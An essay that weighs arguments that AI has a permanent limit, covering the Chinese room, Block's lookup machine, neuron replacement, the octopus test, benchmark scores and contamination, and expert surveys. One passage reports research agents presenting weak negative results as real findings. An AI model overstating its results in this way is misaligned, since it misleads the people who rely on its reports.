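Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp. But it would not know that these properties matter and that pushing the block to the left doesn't. They think the robot could reach its goal only by luck, because each step looks useless until the last one succeeds.

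This is a good account of a robot that starts with no experience. A robot that had already broken other things could have learned that hard edges concentrate force, and could then look for one. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* proposes a design in which a robot would associate its actions with what it feels and draw on those memories to recognise uses that nobody taught it. The article treats such insights as something that must be computable from memory, but it does not report a robot that improvises as well as people do.

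Experiments in simulated worlds have gone further. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI had programs play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps, rewarding them only for hiding or seeking. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. When the hiders began locking the ramps in place, the seekers found they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not expected. But the programs needed hundreds of millions of games to reach this point in a world much simpler than ours, while the crow Betty bent her wire without any training.

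Accidents can give a robot new possibilities as well. In *Emergence of Organisms*, Roli and Kauffman describe an imaginary floor-sweeping robot that bumps into something and gets a dent. The dent fits bumps in the floor near the charging sockets, so the robot can now find the sockets sooner. Nobody designed or predicted this advantage. Roli and colleagues nevertheless deny that having a body solves the problem, because the robot's program still has to recognise what the body can do.

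One case suggests that a program can do at least some of this. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues damaged the legs of a six-legged robot without telling its program what was wrong. The program tried a few ways of walking and usually found one that worked within two minutes. It could do this because it had already stored about 13,000 ways of walking, using a simulation of the undamaged robot. Roli and colleagues could fairly object that the program was choosing from a list, but the list contained only movements, and some of them worked for injuries that had not been simulated.

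They also cite the levelling off of artificial life programs such as Avida as support for their theory. The more ordinary explanations fit it equally well, and POET's longer run on richer terrain slightly favours those explanations.

### Would a built organism count?

Roli and colleagues' basic claim is that algorithms have no goals of their own, and that an AI system's goals come from its designers. An organism's parts continually make and repair one another, and together they maintain the boundary between the organism and its surroundings. The organism has to keep this up to stay alive, so things can be good or bad for it, and it can have its own goals.

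A computer can represent at least the abstract pattern of this self-maintenance. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen drew a diagram of it and argued that no single model captures everything such a system can do. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that others have since modelled the diagram in a program, but they would say that the program only describes self-maintenance and doesn't depend on it to survive.

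They conclude only that systems equivalent to Turing machines must fall short, and they name building robots out of living cells as a way around this limit. In 2020 researchers in the United States used an evolutionary algorithm to design tiny moving bodies, then built them from frog cells. A machine made wholly of living cells would not settle the dispute about artificial intelligence, so a self-maintaining system made from other materials would be a much better test. It would meet the condition that Roli and colleagues set, and if it matched human intelligence, it would refute Landgrebe and Smith.

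Landgrebe and Smith think nobody could build a living organism. According to Rapaport, they argue that engineering life would require adequate models of all the parts an organism needs to survive, and that each of those parts is itself a complex system. Biologists have come closer than this suggests, by building a working genome without a full model of it. In 2016 a team led by Craig Venter made a bacterium that lived on a laboratory-built genome of 473 genes, 149 of which had functions the team did not know. The team had copied the genes from nature and put them into an existing cell, so it did not create life from scratch.

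There may also be no sharp line between organisms and machines. In *Evolution as Cosmic Cognition* (Segall 2024), the philosopher Matt Segall and the researcher Richard Watson agree that living organisation is a matter of degree, while Jaeger and his colleagues hold that organisms differ in kind from everything else in the physical world. If Segall and Watson are right, machines could acquire more and more of what organisms have without anyone having to make a complete organism.

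Roli and colleagues take seriously the objection that experiments might be unable to distinguish real agency from a sophisticated algorithm that mimics it. They answer that their theory explains more about living things than its rivals do, which may be a good reason to accept it as biology. But if an algorithm could mimic an organism so well that no experiment revealed the difference, it would already do everything human-level AI has to do.

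## Testing a limit drawn from meaning and consciousness

A machine that behaved exactly like a person might still understand nothing and feel nothing. This possibility puts no limit on what machines can do, although people often take it as a reason to believe that machines must fall short of us. An argument for a limit would have to show that a machine couldn't do the things we do. Searle and Block, the best-known defenders of the claim that a machine could do everything we do without a mind, both begin by imagining a machine that performs perfectly.

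### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. His example was a program from Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could use stored information about restaurants to answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story.

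Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand:

1. He sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes.
2. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for which characters to hand back in response to which.
3. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program, and what he hands back answers.
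4. The rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.
5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because the program manipulates symbols only by their shapes, and any meaning they have comes from the people who write and read them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his wider target is functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the causal role it plays, not the material it is made of.

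A common answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle responds by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside the man, and Searle argues that he still doesn't understand Chinese. If someone suggests that a separate part of him does, Searle objects that the only evidence is the good answers, and whether good answers are enough to show understanding is the question in dispute.

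That is fair, but Searle also assumes that nothing in the man could understand Chinese unless the man himself did, which his opponents dispute. Intuition is a poor guide here because the process would be enormous. The language model GPT-3 performs about 350 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word it produces. A man doing one operation a second would need about 11,000 years to produce one.

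The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands only the rules. He adds that anyone who makes this reply concedes that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols.

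Searle deals with brain simulation in a similar way. Suppose a program reproduces the firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man doing the same with water pipes, opening and closing a valve for each synapse until the right answer comes out. He thinks it is absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese.

None of this limits what a machine can do, since the fourth step of the story assumes that the machine performs as well as a native speaker. Searle also doesn't claim that people could never build a mind. He says a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and he allows that a different chemistry from ours might provide them. As an argument for a permanent limit, the Chinese room would fail the test of naming a capacity that an observer could check, and it wouldn't rule out machines that do more than run a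 program.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argues that no behaviour is good enough to guarantee intelligence. He imagines programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each new sentence from the interrogator, searching for conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

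The machine would pass an hour-long version of Turing's test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares it to a man called Jones, who seems brilliant at chess until you learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

The list would be impossibly long. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, with 100 of them in an hour's conversation. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also extends the idea beyond conversation. Sense organs could work with a finite number of possible inputs, so programmers could in principle list a response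 to every sequence of sights and sounds. A robot using that list would have every behavioural capacity people have.

Block is therefore even further than Searle from claiming a limit on performance. His example also suggests that a real machine that coped with long and varied conversations would have to do something more efficient than looking up whole replies, since nobody could build the full list. This might still not be intelligence in Block's sense, because he thinks that even a computer that calculated the path of every particle in your body, and so behaved exactly as you would, would not be intelligent.

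### What a measure of behaviour leaves out

Chalmers sets both objections aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour. He defends this choice by arguing that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds. His measure makes sense if we want to know what machines could do, but critics can reasonably say that it leaves out what matters most.

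Block's complaint is about the word "intelligence". We ordinarily care how someone produced a good performance, which is why we stop admiring Jones. Other critics are more concerned about ethics. The neuroscientist Anil Seth pointed out in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (January 2026) that a conscious machine might suffer and might deserve rights. If people gave rights to a machine that only seemed conscious, they could needlessly lose the ability to switch it off.

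Chalmers agrees that consciousness matters. Someone might have their brain scanned and destroyed in the hope of living on as a computer emulation. If the emulation had no experiences, he says, that person would arguably no longer exist, however well it imitated them. So a critic can accept that machines could match every human ability and still think the most important question, whether those machines would be conscious, is unanswered.

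### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers also argues that a machine with the right organisation would be conscious. Suppose that tiny devices enter your brain, and each one learns to respond to signals exactly as a particular neuron does and then takes its place. The remaining neurons receive the same signals as before, so your behaviour doesn't change. If you used to say that you were conscious, you still do. Eventually your whole brain is electronic. Chalmers considers what could have happened to your experience along the way:

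- *It vanished suddenly.* Replacing one neuron, or some tiny part of one, would then have ended a full conscious life, which seems extremely unlikely.
- *It faded.* At some point you might have been seeing only in black and white while describing a colourful sunset. You would have been badly mistaken about your own experience, although your brain was working as well as ever.
- *It stayed.* Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible.

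He concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. He thinks a simulated consciousness would be conscious, just as a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

Seth collects several objections to Chalmers's argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). One, from Block, is that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on living material, it would change as the material was replaced, and people don't always notice changes in their experience. For example, some patients with Anton syndrome, who have gone blind because of brain damage, insist that they can see. But they walk into furniture, whereas the person in Chalmers's story would behave normally. Chalmers's argument makes a good case that organisation is enough for consciousness, but it doesn't prove it.

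Seth's other main objection is that nobody could make a perfect replacement. Some neurons apparently fire to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism, so an electronic substitute would need a metabolism or an imitation of one. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes. A substitute would have to detect it in too many places to be practical. According to Seth, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that such differences would change how the person behaves as well as what happens inside.

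This comes closer to a limit on performance than anything in Searle. It is a serious problem for Chalmers's argument, which requires behaviour to stay exactly the same. It matters much less for human-level AI, which doesn't have to copy any particular person. Seth accepts that digital computers can approximate many continuous and random processes.

### Does consciousness need a living body?

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that we perceive the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals, and that the brain keeps correcting this guess as new signals arrive. The brain also predicts the body's state, and uses these predictions to keep things such as heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits. Seth thinks emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the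 inside, which is why they feel good or bad.

Even single cells must constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive. Seth thinks this makes it hard to separate what a brain does from what it is. Software is easier to separate from its hardware, because the same program can run on many kinds of machine. A program could even pause for a million years between two steps and still be carrying out the same computation, whereas a cell that stopped rebuilding itself would die.

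Seth says that he has no conclusive argument and that his view is a minority one. One of his reasons is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. This is weak evidence, since all those things are also made of carbon compounds, and Seth doesn't think that life has to be carbon-based.

Some replies to Seth's 2025 article sympathise with his general approach but doubt the details. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the defence of a biological view but thinks it is probably a mistake to base it so heavily on prediction. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, in which case a machine might have them too. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and surprising abilities in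 very simple systems. It concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what a conscious thing can be made of.

Seth also warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a simulated stomach doesn't digest food. This is a good point about consciousness, but it doesn't apply to most cognitive work. If a simulated mathematician wrote out a valid proof, the proof would be real. The results of thinking are mostly words, numbers, decisions and instructions to muscles, and a computer can produce all of these. Seth wouldn't necessarily disagree, because he describes intelligence as mainly about doing and consciousness as mainly about being, and he thinks today's AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways.

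### The octopus and the bear

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published an argument that did connect meaning with performance. Their paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, defined meaning as the relation between what people say and what they intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation.

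They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk easily. When A describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can imitate B's past replies and say that this is a great idea. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't invent anything useful, and its deception fails.

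Bender and Koller tried a similar request on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. The model also could not reliably complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that any model trained only on text would have the same problem. They also argued that a model trained on Java programs, without seeing any inputs or outputs, could not learn to run them.

The prediction about arithmetic failed almost immediately. GPT-3, which also came out in 2020 and learned only from text, got every two-digit addition in its developers' test right after seeing a few examples, and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. Later chatbots suggest backing away slowly from a bear and can explain how to tie a sharp stone to a stick. In 2024 Alex Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work out what 800 short Python programs would produce, and it was right 81 per cent of the time when it reasoned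 step by step.

Bender and Koller could reply that these systems had far more help than the octopus. Text from the internet includes sums with their answers, programs with their outputs, and advice from people who have encountered bears. Many later systems also learned from pictures and from people's ratings of their replies. This reply is a fair defence of the strict claim that text alone can't teach meaning as they define it. But if ordinary text contains that much help, we can no longer use the claim to predict which tasks a system trained on such text will fail.

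Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a simpler case in 2022. They trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to choose legal moves more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The researchers could work out where the pieces were from the network's internal activity, and when they changed that activity, the network changed its moves to fit the new position. It had apparently built something like a map of the board from the lists alone. Othello is much simpler than the example of the island and the bear, but the result shows that a system can learn a good deal about something it has never observed from patterns in descriptions of it.

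Even if the octopus argument had worked, it would have shown only that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Bender and Koller did not argue that a system with cameras or a body must fail.

### From missing experience to missing ability

To show that a lack of consciousness permanently limits artificial intelligence, a critic would have to show both that some task people can do requires conscious experience and that no artificial system could ever have it.

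Seth's 2025 article touches on the first of these. He says that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence, but he also thinks it plausible that the laws of nature allow either one without the other. His example, regret, instead suggests that one kind of experience requires intelligence. To feel regret rather than simple disappointment, a creature probably has to be able to compare what it did with what it might have done.

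People with blindsight provide better evidence for the critic. After damage to the visual cortex, they say they see nothing in part of their field of view. They can often point to objects there when asked to guess, but they make little use of this ability unprompted, so conscious sight seems to help. But the damage also destroyed brain circuits, and that loss alone might explain the difference.

To separate the two, a critic would need a case where the processing stayed intact but the experience disappeared, and the ability disappeared with it. It is hard to see how that could happen if the brain is a physical system, so the critic would probably need to accept a form of Cartesian dualism in which no artificial system could even approximate the mind's effect on behaviour.

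Searle and Seth both allow that an artificial system could have experience. Searle thinks that a machine with the brain's causal powers would have a mind. Seth doubts that ordinary digital computers could be conscious, but he doesn't rule out artificial consciousness, and he worries more about brain tissue grown in laboratories than about chatbots. Their arguments give good reason to doubt that a computer with human abilities would have a mind like ours, but no reason to think that a computer couldn't have those abilities.

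## Weighing what AI systems have done

What AI systems have done so far can refute some claims about a permanent limit, but it can't prove that a limit exists. When a machine performs a task, anyone who said that no machine ever would is wrong, but this doesn't refute critics who named a different task or none at all. When a machine fails, we learn only that this machine failed on that date and under those conditions. The successes are also limited evidence for human-level AI, because its defenders have to show that one system can match people in virtually all domains.

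### Predictions that named a task

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would beat everyone at it. He thought only a generally intelligent program would play that well, and that it might prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hofstadter had overestimated how much intelligence chess requires, though he had not claimed that machines couldn't think. Deep Blue's win therefore also showed that winning at chess is poor evidence of general ability.

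The same year, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In 2004, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules a driver follows when turning left across oncoming traffic. In 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Levy and Murnane may have been right about the rules, but engineers could train much of the system on data instead.

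Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2021 that AI models can't emulate the shifting contexts and intentions of a dialogue. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of Turing's game in which each interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. Interrogators picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. This easily meets the standard that Turing predicted programs would reach by about 2000. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly object that five minutes is too short to test a real dialogue, but they would then have to say how long a conversation, and what kind, would count.

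Optimists have a bad record too. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Hut, Levy and Murnane all reasoned from the difficulty of seeing how a machine could do the task, and these cases are a good reason to give that kind of reasoning little weight. They don't show that every predicted limit will be overcome, because people mostly retell the predictions that failed.

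### Three benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The benchmark ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles about coloured grids. In each one, the solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. People can solve all of the puzzles without training. In May 2025 a leading model scored 3.0 per cent. The best entry in a competition that ended that November scored 24 per cent, and by July 2026 a leading model had scored 92.5 per cent.

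FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5 per cent. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later found errors in 42 per cent of the problems across all tiers and published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set. The corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent would have meant solving only about 9 per cent of the others.

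*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of simple games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, while the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

The scoring makes that gap look larger than it was. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for a level is (human actions / AI actions)^2, with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that completed every level but took five times as many actions as the human figure would score 4 per cent.

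Scores also depend on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, uses a standard harness for every model. It has also added one that lets a model use its developer's memory features.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | March | about 0.5% | no figure |
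| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows that failing a test can be weak evidence of a model's limits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3 per cent after turning on two settings, one that kept the reasoning and another that summarised old material instead of cutting it off. This may not be exactly comparable with the 7.8 per cent score, since the difference is nearly fivefold and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold rise. Even so, much of the model's apparent weakness came from the test.

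The same problem can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent when the two models had used different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months. That is still remarkable, especially as GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43 per cent three months before GPT-5.6, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

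The benchmark's designers wrongly expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, because even a successful AI might need far more exploration. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its developer's memory features, used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and, as Majumdar argues, a score measures performance on one mix of tasks, not generality itself.

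### Leaked answers and broken tests

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that benchmark scores show much about ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the unrepaired code, and passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. Top models scored around 80 per cent.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on this benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. One test rejected working repairs unless they named a function "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned.

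OpenAI also found that models from three companies had been trained on some of the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of the official fix when given only a problem's identification number. This kind of leak is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid when the problems and their solutions are public.

Contamination raises scores, while unfair tests lower them. About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84 per cent. If a model scores 80 per cent, we can't tell from the score alone whether it is nearly as good as the benchmark could show or has memorised a good deal.

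Landgrebe and Smith contrast these results with SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks on which leading models scored only about 23 per cent at release. They attribute the lower scores partly to the use of private code, though they acknowledge that the tasks are also harder. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives 23.3 per cent as an early score on the 731 public tasks, so private code can't explain that figure. Scores on those tasks rose to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

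OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation to use it. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete repairs pass. If OpenAI's estimate is about right, broken tasks can't account for most of the improvement. Even if the later model passed every broken task, it must have got its other 50.3 points from the sound tasks, which make up 70 per cent of the set, so it passed at least 72 per cent of those. The earlier model can't have passed more than a third of them, even if it failed every broken task. Contamination might account for some of the improvement, although OpenAI had found far fewer signs of leaks in SWE-bench Pro than in the older benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete official repair.

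Other evidence supports Landgrebe and Smith's suspicion. They cite researchers who hid one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and found that some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to do without having seen the question. They also cite evidence that companies tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and published only the best result. In October 2026 the organisation Artificial Analysis rebuilt its widely used index around many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. Chinese open models' scores fell by tens of per cent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. The fall might be due to leaked answers or to harder tasks.

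Keeping the questions secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because a company can still train a model on the same type of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less in these games than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

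### Problems that nobody had solved

Landgrebe and Smith go on to make a prediction that people can test. If examiners keep renewing their tests and hold the new material back from training, they say, machines will fail because they can't cope with sequences of tokens that were absent from their training material. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

The claim that language models only repeat their training data, taken literally, was already false in 2020, when GPT-3 got most of its three-digit additions right. Its developers searched the training data for the 2,000 sums in their test and found only 17, so the model must have learned something about how to add.

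Landgrebe and Smith probably mean sequences that are new in a deeper way. Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of that, because no training text can contain a correct solution that nobody has found. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. The conjecture says that if a network stays connected when any single link is cut, one can always choose a set of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. If the solution is correct, contamination doesn't explain it. The model may have combined known techniques, but mathematicians usually do the same.

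Their better reply is that mathematics doesn't change while someone is working on it. The rules of a game in ARC-AGI-3 don't change either. Their theory is about non-ergodic processes in a changing world, and these successes come from more orderly domains, where the theory allows that machines can do well. A fairer test would need tasks with no fixed rules and no agreed way to tell when they are finished.

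### Research and physical work

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent, a program that lets a language model plan and act over many steps. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as if reviewing for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

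The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas much like those of the original authors. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They arranged dozens of rounds of AI review, as instructed. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also exceeded the page limit and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

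This study is good evidence of a gap in judgement that most benchmarks don't measure, but it is small, and the graders knew that a machine had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but they did not test Astra. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, and many capable people would also fail to produce a publishable paper in six days. A critic arguing for a permanent limit would still have to explain why no future system could learn to abandon a bad idea or use the rest of its budget.

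Machines are more uneven at physical tasks. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their autonomous drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, on a course it had practised in simulation. Household work has been much harder. In a 2025 competition involving fifty chores in a simulated home, the winning entry scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished chores. That result may already be out of date, but nobody has shown a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar house and do whatever a competent person could do there. Robots have no supply of training data comparable to the text that language models learned from, so this gap is unsurprising and there is little reason to think it permanent.

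### Borrowed intelligence

People wrote that text, so another objection is that the intelligence in a language model's answers may really be theirs, just as Block credited his lookup machine's jokes to its programmers.

An AI system's success sometimes clearly depends on human work. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. The harness's builders had supplied the strategy, and it didn't transfer. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, therefore objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about it but accepts general features that any customer can use.

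Astra's performance is harder to dismiss in this way. It invented a compact notation to keep track of the games. When ARC Prize's partners let it run code, it wrote its own tools, including programs to find a route through a maze, then to fight guards, and then to predict patrols. It had learned to program from human code, but nobody had given it those programs. People borrow from others too. A mathematician who uses calculus didn't invent it, and a person who had never learned a language from anyone would fail most of these tests.

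A system trained on human work isn't necessarily limited to the level of the people it learned from, though a critic might argue that it is. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated up to 1000, a beginner's level, and it reached a rating of about 1500. Different players make different mistakes, so the move that most of them favour is often better than the one a particular player would choose. However, a model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

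The objection also applies only to systems that learn from people, and AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without studying any human games. Nobody has built a system that develops abilities as broad as a person's without learning from people. But even if human-level AI turns out to need human writing to learn from, as every educated person does, it will still be able to do the work.

### What experts believe

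Many experts doubt that present methods will lead to human-level AI, but that is different from believing in a permanent limit. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports Chollet's complaint that OpenAI set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years because the industry became so absorbed in language models. This complaint makes sense only if AGI is attainable by some other route. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, but the question did not cover other approaches.

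The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. At least half of the experts therefore gave no more than a 20 per cent chance to all other outcomes combined, including a later arrival, a ban, a catastrophe and a permanent limit. So only a minority of these experts seem to believe in a permanent limit on non-physical work, although the survey didn't ask about it directly.

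AI researchers' opinions are weak evidence about what is possible. Their answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. People who expect AI to succeed may also be more likely to choose a career in it. And knowing how to train a neural network doesn't give anyone special insight into whether physics is computable or whether a living body can do something that no artefact could.
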